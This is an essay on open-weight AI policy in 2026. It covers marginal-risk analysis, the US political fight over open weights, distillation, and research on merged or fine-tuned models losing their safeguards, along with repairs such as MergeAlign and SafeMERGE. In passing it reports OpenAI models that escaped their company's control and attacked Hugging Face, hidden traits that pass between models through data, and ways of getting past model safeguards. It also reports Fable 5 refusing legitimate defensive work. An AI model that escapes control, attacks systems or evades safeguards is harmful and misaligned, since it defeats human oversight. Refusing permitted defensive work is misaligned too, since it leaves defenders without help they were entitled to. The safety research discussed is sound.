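Another argument for open weights is that closed models concentrate power. The developer of a closed model decides alone what it will do for everyone who uses it, and if thousands of products depend on that model, they share its faults. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws that exposed many computers at once because so many used the same few processor designs. Investment is concentrated too. According to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to US start-ups in the first half of 2026. Open weights reduce concentration mainly by letting more companies compete to build products on the models. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open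 weights would do much to reduce concentration among chipmakers.

### Marginal risk

The case for open weights can hold even if open models cause some harm. Supporters argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, older open models or a search engine. If a model explains something dangerous that is already in a library book, publishing the model may add very little danger.

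Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a framework of six steps, which they adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens, or could happen, without open models.
3. Establish what already protects people against it, such as spam filters or criminal law.
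4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm or defeat those protections.
5. Work out how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, including by using the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties behind the analysis.

Suppose a developer trains a small coding model on a stronger model's answers about security flaws and publishes the small model's weights. A criminal gang with few skilled hackers might then run the small model privately to find flaws in the software of companies that are slow to install updates. Such gangs already have earlier open models and free tools for probing software. The companies already have some protection, including layered security and the rewards that software makers pay to people who report flaws.

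For the fourth step, suppose that on a test of 100 known flaws the teacher finds 90, the student finds 66, and the best model that anyone could already download finds 60. Releasing the student then raises the number of flaws a downloadable model can find by 6, though a newspaper might report that a free model now finds two-thirds of them. The student is a weaker tool than the teacher, but the teacher's owner can monitor what customers do with it, while nobody monitors the student. How much that matters depends on how well the monitoring works. Kapoor and colleagues point out that defenders also look for flaws, so a service may struggle to tell an attack from routine maintenance.

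On the fifth step, defenders could run the student on their own code and fix what it finds, though this does little for companies that don't install the fixes. Integration causes the most trouble for the sixth step, which assumes the gang uses the student as published. If somebody merges the student with a model that is good at writing exploits, the score of 66 no longer applies to the model the gang has.

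Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but considerable risk in the making of sexual images of people without their consent. Open image models let people with no skill make pictures of a particular person, many ran on a phone or laptop, and users could easily get round the safeguards. The researchers also checked seven published studies of misuse against the framework and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they added that this didn't make those studies wrong.

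The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024, long before a model could build a chain of exploits like the one GPT-6 Astra built. It also depended on two assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The framework remains more useful than that conclusion, but a new analysis would have to start again from the models of 2026.

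It has a weakness because every release raises the baseline for the next one, which matters for a technology people improve by reusing it. In the example, the public could start with a model that finds 60 flaws and then get five releases that each find 6 more than the last. The fifth would match the teacher's 90, though no single release would have looked alarming. A regulator could guard against this by also measuring each release against a fixed starting point. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) raises a related problem, that a comparison made on the day of release misses what happens later, when other people fine-tune the model and weaken its protections. It proposes explicit triggers for further evaluation, and the most intensive testing for any open release that exceeds the best closed models.

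That last recommendation follows from the concept of marginal risk. The measure favours publishing a model that resembles what people can already download and counts against publishing one far ahead of everything else. It does not settle the cases in between. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

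### From the NTIA report to the July 2026 letter

US policy was at first close to the supporters' position. In 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his administration's AI Action Plan, released that July, also encouraged open models.

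In the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. White House official Michael Kratsios accused a Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's technology to build its own model. Infobae's *Las grandes tecnológicas le escribieron a Washington* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said sanctions were possible. Some people in the industry wanted quieter measures. According to LeMagIT's *Défense de l’IA open weight*, Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that the government didn't need to ban Chinese open models, because agencies could create enough legal uncertainty to deter regulated companies from using them.

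On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter asking the US government not to restrict open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the text. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Mozilla. Google, Amazon, SpaceX and OpenAI joined later, and the list grew to nearly 150 names, then to more than 270 by 3 August.

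The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders still need models comparable to the attackers', and that "relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe", because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. It describes distillation as a widely used technique in a long tradition of building on earlier technology. It also accepts that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern, and asks the government to address them through targeted legal and commercial rules.

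Many signatories would profit from what they ask for. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, an editorial that supports open weights, observes that Nvidia sells more chips when there are many small builders, and that OpenAI signed a defence of distillation after accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. Those motives don't make the arguments wrong, and the companies on the other side have motives too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as Trump administration adviser David Sacks see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition.

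Anthropic was the only leading American AI developer that didn't sign. In a statement on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities were a public good. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control, and he agreed with its proposed treatment of distillation. But he rejected its claims about safety, arguing that open weights don't necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access doesn't necessarily help defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even if all went well.

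He instead proposed keeping powerful chips out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He expected those tests to show whether a particular open model was too risky. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that Anthropic was in effect asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open-weight models in the United States, since products built on those models depend on the models continuing to improve. That seems to overstate the July statement, which would let American companies use the models, but it is a fair warning that the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation could reduce the supply of new ones.

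The two sides are closer than the fight over signatures suggests. Their disagreement is about what evidence to require before a release. The letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests first. The letter's standard is reasonable for a model no more capable than those already available, but poor for one that might help someone make a biological weapon, because the weights would already be public by the time anyone demonstrated the harm.

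thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, as a national version of state laws on safety reporting, with an added power to order emergency shutdowns. The bill's full licensing scheme would cover only companies with very large revenues and AI spending, so most developers of open models would be exempt. Some supporters of open weights still object that a regulator could later lower the thresholds.

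### Should American companies distil American models?

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, one of the letter's signatories, goes further than the letter. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) collects remarks he made in September, days after US security agencies warned about Chinese distillation. Tan said he would do nothing about it. He suggested "an American distillation regime", in which small American companies would train open-weight models on the answers of the best closed ones, openly and as paying customers, without stolen credentials or false accounts.

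Tan thinks AI companies overreach when they dictate what customers may do with answers they have paid for. He adds that these companies trained their models on enormous amounts of human writing without asking permission, so the resulting intelligence should be closer to a public good. He most fears that a single company with the most money and the best researchers will leave everyone else behind.

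Amodei's main objection to distillation is that it lets Chinese developers come within months of the American frontier without the chips they would otherwise need. Tan's proposal only partly avoids this objection, because anyone in China could download the American student models. Tan also accepts that closed models must stay expensive enough to pay for their development, and calls the balance "a tightrope". If a cheap copy appeared soon after every new model, customers would have less reason to pay for the original. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* lists terms that such a scheme would have to settle: who qualifies, how far behind the frontier their access should be, what they pay, and which abilities stay off limits. If any abilities were off limits, the scheme would no longer be free reuse.

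The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* offers another way to get American open models. The leading developers want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against threats such as distillation. The paper proposes granting it only to those that agree to publish the weights of capable models on a regular schedule. Each model would first be independently tested for danger, which Tan's proposal doesn't guarantee.

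People in the Chinese AI industry defend distillation in terms much like the letter's. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), a report for the business outlet Yicai, quotes Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist of the Chinese AI company AInnovation, as saying that owners of closed models see distillation as an infringement, while open developers see it as a legitimate inheritance and a normal part of technical progress. Huang Zhenxin, who heads Moonshot's enterprise business, instead denied that Kimi K3 was a distilled copy and said its improvement came from original design. Zhang's argument would excuse distillation even if Moonshot had done it, but a developer who considers the technique normal could still object to a company using thousands of fraudulent accounts to get the answers.

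### What restricting access has cost

Supporters of open weights can point to cases in which restrictions hindered legitimate work. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped the company's control attacked Hugging Face. Yacine Jernite, head of machine learning at Hugging Face and one of Kapoor's co-authors, told CNBC that his company first tried to analyse the attack with Claude Fable 5. The attempt failed because the model's safeguards could not identify its work as defensive. Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

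A supporter of restriction can answer that Hugging Face needed access as a vetted defender, and that publishing the weights would have helped attackers too. A few weeks earlier, Zvi Mowshowitz had argued for giving defenders a head start in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, where he called it a bad outcome for attackers and defenders to have the same model. But a head start helps only defenders who were vetted before an attack begins, and the rest may find a weaker model that answers their requests more useful than a stronger one that refuses them.

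#### The suspension of Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June affected far more people. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that both models now came under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports of sensitive technology (Dasgupta, 2026, *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*). Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic turned both models off for every customer rather than try to sort customers by nationality.

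Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed the government had learned of a way to get past Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* notes that the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The timing made critics worry about political favouritism, though it doesn't prove any.

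The government let Mythos return before Fable, the public version, even though Mythos had fewer safeguards. The reported concern was that ordinary users could get past Fable's safeguards, and limiting Mythos to selected organisations controls who uses it. On 26 June, Anthropic said that it had permission to provide Mythos to some "trusted" American organisations, and Mowshowitz puts their number at more than 100. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as two weeks of work with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at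 the government's request.

Any company that had built Fable into a product through a harness risked losing that part of the product overnight. Mondaq advised such companies to search their internal tools, automated agents and customer systems for hidden calls to the suspended models. A company running downloaded weights would not have had this problem. Governments outside the United States have particular reason to consider this risk, since the order was aimed at their citizens.

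Supporters of restriction, who want developers to keep the power to withdraw a model, can reply that Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, so a well-designed product could have switched to one of them. They can also blame how the government used its power. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts. Such a process would make sudden suspensions rarer, but it would not help a business abroad that wants no foreign government to have this power. For that business, independence may be worth using a somewhat weaker open model.

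#### OpenAI and Cursor

A supplier can also withdraw a model for reasons of its own. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, the maker of a popular coding assistant, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI.

Businesses often decline to supply their competitors, and Cursor can call models from other developers. These points reasonably support OpenAI's commercial freedom, but they have little to do with the case for restricting dangerous abilities, because a change of owner doesn't make a coding assistant more likely to help criminals. If governments come to rely on controlled services for safety, they could require suppliers to give a safety reason before cutting off an existing customer. This would protect companies in Cursor's position without requiring anyone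 to publish weights, although it would also limit a freedom that most other software suppliers have.

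## The case for allowing integration and testing the result

A government could let builders combine models freely and make them responsible for what they build. Builders would have to treat the combined system as a new one by testing it before release, fixing any faults the tests reveal, and keeping a record of the models and data that went into it. Song and Zheng warn in their merging survey that a merged model can have weaknesses that none of its source models had, so good test results for the source models would not be enough.

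Researchers have argued for parts of this position separately. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) advises developers to check the safety of every model before merging it and to keep checking before deployment. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a student model can pick up its teacher's trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, concludes that safety evaluations may need to examine where models come from and how developers produce the training data.

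This argument assumes that builders can afford repairs. If the only way to fix an unsafe combination were to repeat the original developer's safety training, a duty to test and repair would effectively ban most small builders from integrating models. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper repairs and found some that take only minutes.

### How merging can spread unsafe behaviour

Hammoud and colleagues studied how merging affects a model's safety, and believed they were the first to do so. They started with two pairs of models. Each pair had a general-purpose model that refused most harmful requests and a specialist that knew more about its field but refused fewer. The researchers gave every model 1,733 unsafe prompts and used a separate model, LLaMA-Guard 2, to classify the replies. In the first pair, Mistral replied safely to 91.5% of the prompts and MAmmoTH, a science and mathematics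 specialist, to 64.8%. In the second, Llama 3 replied safely to 97.9% and OpenBioLLM, a biology specialist, to 48.3%.

They first merged each pair with existing methods, trying many settings and keeping the merge that was most accurate in the specialist's field. With TIES, both merges were more accurate than either parent, but the Mistral merge replied safely to only 72.7% of the prompts and the Llama merge to 89.3%. A developer who tested only accuracy would not have seen this problem. When a program chose the scaling factors using only examples from the specialist's field, safe replies fell to 61.6% for the Mistral merge, below both of its parents, and to 79.8% for the Llama merge.

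The unsafe model did not dominate every merge, although the paper is subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch" and *AlignMerge* (2025), which proposes a newer merging method, summarises the finding as showing that a single misaligned specialist can dominate the merged model. The first Llama merge, at 89.3%, was much closer to its safe parent than to its unsafe one. The damage depended on the models and on how the researchers chose the settings.

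Hammoud and colleagues also tested a merged model that was already on Hugging Face and had been downloaded more than 3,000 times. It combined seven models using DARE. The merged model replied safely to 53.0% of the prompts, while the seven original models ranged from 61.8% to 93.0%. They describe merging models without considering safety as a widespread habit among users of open models.

### Including safety in the merge

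Hammoud and colleagues proposed treating safety as one more skill that the merge should preserve. Their remedy has two steps:

1. **Generate examples.** A model without safeguards writes harmful questions, and all the models in the merge answer them. LLaMA-Guard 2 picks out the refusals, and the program keeps one at random for each question. If no model refuses, it discards the question. Each specialist also writes and answers questions about its own field.
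2. **Choose the mix.** A search program tries different scaling factors for the task vectors and looks for the merge that best reproduces both sets of answers.

The search minimises

total loss = safety loss + α × specialist loss

where each loss measures how improbable the merged model finds the example answers, and α sets how much the specialist answers count. The researchers used α = 0.3. In each round, the program makes several merges with different settings, computes their losses, and picks new settings close to the best ones. A run of 100 rounds took about 45 minutes on four data-centre graphics processors. It is this fast because the program adjusts only the few numbers that control the mix and never trains the models' billions of weights. For the same reason, it can't create refusals that none of the parents had, so at least one parent must already be safe. The models must also use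 the same format for conversations.

Adding the safety examples raised the share of safe replies from 80.1% to 96.1% in a Llama merge that combined DARE and TIES, while its accuracy in biology stayed at 73.8%. The equivalent Mistral merge improved from 60.6% to 78.3% and also became more accurate, but it was still 13 points less safe than Mistral alone. A merge of three models gave a similar result, scoring 48.3% without the safety examples and 81.1% with them, compared with 91.6% for its safest parent model. LM-Cocktail, a simpler method that weights each model by how well it answers the examples, gained only two or three points from the safety examples.

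The method needs little data. The main experiments used 1,000 safety examples and 1,000 specialist ones and reached a safety score of 96.0%, but 200 of each reached 95.6%. With 500 of each the score was 93.0%, so differences of two or three points in these experiments may be noise. The scores may also overstate the method's safety somewhat, because LLaMA-Guard 2 both selected the refusals used in the search and graded the finished merge.

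### Adding an alignment vector

Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, found a repair that needs no examples at all. Their method, MergeAlign, works on a specialist whose base model also has a well-behaved general-purpose descendant. The specialist's task vector serves as the domain vector and the general-purpose model's as the alignment vector, and MergeAlign adds both to the base:

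repaired weights = base weights + domain vector + alignment vector

This is ordinary task arithmetic with both scaling factors set to 1. The researchers tried smaller factors and got worse results. They applied the method to medical and financial specialists built on Llama 3, using Meta's chat version of Llama 3 as the safe model. The merge took three or four minutes on one graphics processor. The medical model's safe replies rose from 67.8% to 99.67% on one set of prompts, and from 29.74% to 98.33% on a set written by people trying to provoke harmful answers. Its average score on medical tests fell only from 61.37 to 61.33. The financial model's safe replies rose from 79.70% to 99.70% on the first set of prompts, while its average score on financial tests fell from 74.47 to 74.07.

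Some individual test scores changed more than those averages. The financial model lost nearly seven points on a test of answering questions about company reports and gained almost nine on another financial test. A bank that wanted the model for reading reports would care more about the loss than the average, so builders have good reason to test the repaired system on the job they want it to do.

Thakkar and colleagues compared MergeAlign with ordinary safety training on 7,000 examples. Retraining all the medical model's weights this way raised its share of safe replies to only 89.55% and lowered its medical score to 58.58. But merging worked much less well on a mathematics model built on Qwen2.5, and reduced both its safety and its mathematical skill. The researchers suspect that reasoning abilities are especially sensitive to changes in the weights. On a coding model from the same family,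 merging improved safety with little loss of coding ability.

A model that refuses more often is not always better. The medical specialist answered a test question about how to make a walkway slippery with a list of methods, while the repaired model warned about the danger of falls. Most people would prefer the warning, but a test that contains only harmful questions can't show whether a model has also started refusing harmless ones.

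### Repairing selected layers

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even if the developer never merges it with an unsafe one. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 on school mathematics problems, and the share of its answers that were harmful on one set of prompts rose from 11.3% to 28.3%. Their repair changes only the layers where fine-tuning seems to have made the model less safe.

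The developer first trains a second adapter on harmful prompts paired with safe answers. Djuhera and colleagues tried between 100 and 2,500 examples from a public dataset and kept the safest result, which a developer can reuse for other fine-tuned versions of the same model. The method then needs to know which way safety training moved the weights. For each layer, it subtracts the base model's weights from the chat model's to get a difference V, and uses V to test the fine-tuning update ΔW:

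C = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖

ρ = cos(ΔW, C ΔW)

Multiplying ΔW by C keeps the part of the update that lies in V's directions. The cosine ρ is 1 if that part points the same way as the whole update, and 0 if the two are perpendicular. If ρ is below a threshold τ, usually about 0.7, the method blends the layer's update with the one from the safe adapter:

merged update = α × fine-tuning update + (1 − α) × safe update

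Suppose a layer has only two weights and V is (1, 0), so safety training changed only the first weight. Two possible fine-tuning updates are (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4). C keeps only the first number of each, which gives cosines of 0.8 and 0.6. With τ = 0.7, the method leaves the first update alone and repairs the second. If the safe adapter's update is (0.5, 0.1) and α is 0.8, the repaired update is (0.34, 0.34), and its cosine is 0.71, just above the threshold.

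The two updates in this example are the same size, so a rule based only on size would treat them alike. Djuhera and colleagues tried a distance rule of this kind on Llama 3.1, and the model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 78.24% to 42.10%. With the cosine rule, SafeMERGE blended 29 of the adapter's 64 updates, and accuracy rose slightly. The table gives results for all four models they fine-tuned on mathematics.

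| Model | Harmful answers before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After SafeMERGE | Maths accuracy, fine-tuned → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 27.37% → 26.96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% | 78.24% → 78.50% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% | 70.13% → 72.90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% | 77.00% → 78.40% |

Three of the repaired models gave fewer harmful answers than they had before fine-tuning, probably because the safe adapter added safety training the original chat models never had. The method's main weakness is that V contains everything chat training changed, including how the model follows instructions, so it is only a rough guide to which parts of the weights affect safety.

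### Keeping a record of models and data

Builders also need records because some faults are hard to find by inspecting the training data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that traits can pass from one model to another through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, even after strict filtering. It suggests that developers may still be able to protect themselves by tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it. Tracing a student model's behaviour back to particular training examples is less promising, since *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that this does not reliably filter out such traits.

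For the Shanghai Jiao Tong project, a useful record would name the three models, describe what each one did, and include the prompts and the rule for choosing answers. For a merge, it would list the parent models, their exact versions and the scaling factors. If someone later found a hidden fault in one of those models, others could use these records to find the systems built from it.

The published seven-model merge shows that records of a model's parents are useful but limited. Hammoud and colleagues knew which models went into it, tested each one, and found three with safety scores below 63%. A careful builder could have left those three out. But the merge scored lower than any of its parents, so the list of parents alone would not have revealed how unsafe it was.

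A record is also only as reliable as its author, and a company that used fraudulent accounts to collect a teacher model's answers has an obvious reason to leave that model out of the record.

### Objections and replies

All these repairs need access to model weights, usually those of more than one model. MergeAlign and SafeMERGE require the specialist, its base model and a related safe model. A builder who calls a closed model through a harness has none of these, but the owner's safeguards still run, and the builder can test the whole product and add filters. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the owner's service, the owner has the weights and can make the repair. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a method for such services because repeating full safety training for every customer would cost too much. It also reports that existing merging repairs make models safer but somewhat less useful.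 The objection is therefore most serious for a builder who has the specialist's weights but no related safe model to merge it with.

Another objection is that testers find only the faults they think to look for. Djuhera and colleagues asked their models harmful questions directly and did not try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model out of refusing. A list of questions also can't show whether a model will take harmful actions nobody asked for, which OpenAI warned Astra might do. The same repair can get very different results on different tests. *SafeGene* (2026), which proposes a rival method, applied SafeMERGE at its default settings to fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and 37.75% of attacks still succeeded on average. The rival method did only a little better, at 33.84%. These figures come from different prompts and fine-tuned models than those in the table, so they don't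 refute the table's results, but a regulator should not accept results from a test the builder chose as proof of safety.

Supporters of testing can reply, correctly, that developers of closed models also rely on imperfect tests when they decide what to release. But those developers can correct a mistake later, while a builder who has published weights cannot recall them. The more harm a combined system could do if misused, the more testing it should have before anyone publishes its weights, and outsiders should do some of that testing. Builders should also test again after trying to restore a model's safety. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) found that the training method that usually restored the most safety also made the models somewhat less useful, and that further safety training sometimes made models with robust safeguards less safe.

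A person who wants the safeguards gone will not apply a repair, and no testing rule can change that. This is the hardest objection to answer, since all three repairs assume a cooperative builder. But many builders lose safeguards by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical questions doesn't want it to explain how to hurt people, and would probably accept a repair that takes four minutes. A rule aimed at such builders could prevent a lot of careless harm. It does little to stop a deliberate attacker, so it can't replace restrictions on access for abilities such as designing biological weapons.

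### What the law requires of firms that modify models

The European Union makes some modifiers responsible. Its 2024 AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

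A modifier who crosses this line must document the change, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data, so the law does require a partial record. If the original model was classed as having systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the new model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. According to the guidelines, the Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from 2 August 2026.

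Hardly any modification is large enough for these duties to apply. The guidelines estimate training computation as 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens. For example, training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold of one third is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning all its weights on 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, and reaching the threshold would take 500,000 times as many. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and presents this as a way to support innovation.

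The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether it has lost safeguards. Llama 3.1 became more than twice as likely to answer harmful prompts after fine-tuning on school mathematics, and a merge can do similar damage with almost no new training. A company that builds a product on a modified model may have separate duties under the Act's rules for AI systems, depending on the product's purpose. A better approach than measuring computing would be to give any modified model that a company releases a short standard test, followed by a fuller evaluation if the model had lost safeguards or gained a dangerous ability.

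The guidelines also treat merging and distillation differently. To decide whether a merged model has systemic risk, its developer must count the computing that went into the weights it combines. If two specialists share a base that took 8 × 10²⁴ operations and each added 1.5 × 10²⁴ in fine-tuning, their merge comes to 1.1 × 10²⁵ with the base counted once. That is above the threshold, although neither specialist reaches it alone. A developer who distils a model need not count the teacher's training, only the computing used to generate non-public answers, including discarded ones. A student could therefore gain much of a powerful teacher's ability and stay below the threshold, unless the Commission designated it as having systemic risk on other grounds.

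Providers of open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. An exempt provider doesn't have to give the information those duties cover to companies building on its model, including the companies most likely to merge it.

Governments could also put duties on the original developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses requiring developers to monitor how customers modify their models, revoke access when they suspect harmful fine-tuning, limit how much computing power customers use for fine-tuning, and refuse customers who have previously broken the rules. These measures would catch some of the people who would never test or repair a model voluntarily. But they work only while the developer keeps the weights on its own machines, so a government that relied on them would still need developers to restrict access to the weights.

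## How much ability transfers

Supporters of restricted access assume that a developer can move an ability into another system for far less than it cost to create. Their argument depends on how complete the copy is as well as on its price, because a cheap copy is less worrying if it lacks the skill people fear. Researchers have measured how much ability transfers reasonably well for small models. For the most powerful models of 2026, there are plenty of test scores and accusations, but neither shows how much one model learned from another.

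### Early evidence on distillation

In 2023 distillation looked like a poor way to copy ability. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that open models trained to imitate closed ones such as ChatGPT picked up their style and persona and followed instructions better, but improved much less in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Paid raters who compared the answers had trouble noticing these shortcomings, so a developer who relied on their ratings would have overestimated the copy's ability.

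The researchers concluded that a company could protect its lead by building a powerful base model. But they thought a rival with an equally capable base model could easily copy the behaviour of the company's model without paying people to write training examples. Developers in several countries have since built much better base models, so the 2023 result is now a poor guide to what student models can learn.

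The best-known evidence that students can learn more than style came from DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained its R1 model to work through problems at length, largely by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. DeepSeek then distilled R1 into a family of smaller students. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey of reasoning models, the students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights and trained on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1. That is about 74 times as many as the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers used.

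*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares distillation with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights by large-scale reinforcement learning, without a teacher. The distilled student of the same size did significantly better on every benchmark, with single-attempt scores between 57.2% and 94.3% on four reasoning tests. DeepSeek concluded that small models need enormous computing power to learn by reinforcement alone and may still not match distilled ones.

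This supports the claim that copying is cheap, at least for small models. The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, but a developer who copies another company's model doesn't pay for that. The comparison also favoured distillation, because DeepSeek owned the teacher and could collect all of its reasoning. An outsider may get less from distillation. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has its models summarise their reasoning, which makes the output less useful for training. DeepSeek itself thought that distillation had limits, and that advancing "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

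### Distillation in late 2026

By November 2026 distillation had become routine in Chinese industry. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents, company disclosures and recruitment notices, for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Many of the projects it describes each copied one particular skill. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, then scoring the answers and training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, and using those plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work.

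Reuters states that distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller systems, but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. This is consistent with DeepSeek's experience, but the article cites no test to support it. The documents are good evidence that many organisations distil American models, but much weaker evidence of how capable the resulting models are.

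#### What officials allege about Kimi K3

US officials have made a stronger claim about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable while evading detection, and that Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 is a distilled copy.

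Even a genuine watermark would show only that a developer had trained on a model's answers, and a student model can train on a teacher's answers without learning much. The dates also limit how much Moonshot could have taken from Fable. Fable went on sale in June and was unavailable for more than half that month, so Moonshot had only a few weeks to use its answers before releasing Kimi K3. Moonshot could have spent longer collecting answers from older Claude models.

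Observers disagree about how much distillation explains Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason these models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, who wrote that Kimi K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". Fedasiuk, who wants sanctions for companies that obtain answers by fraud, also thinks many people in Washington overestimate the technique. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot itself developed its method of running swarms of agents. These are informed opinions, and nobody on either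 side has published a measurement of how much the teacher model contributed.

#### What governments have measured

Whatever Kimi K3's origins, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have measured its ability to carry out cyberattacks. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They also tested American models, with safeguards turned off so that refusals would not lower those models' scores.

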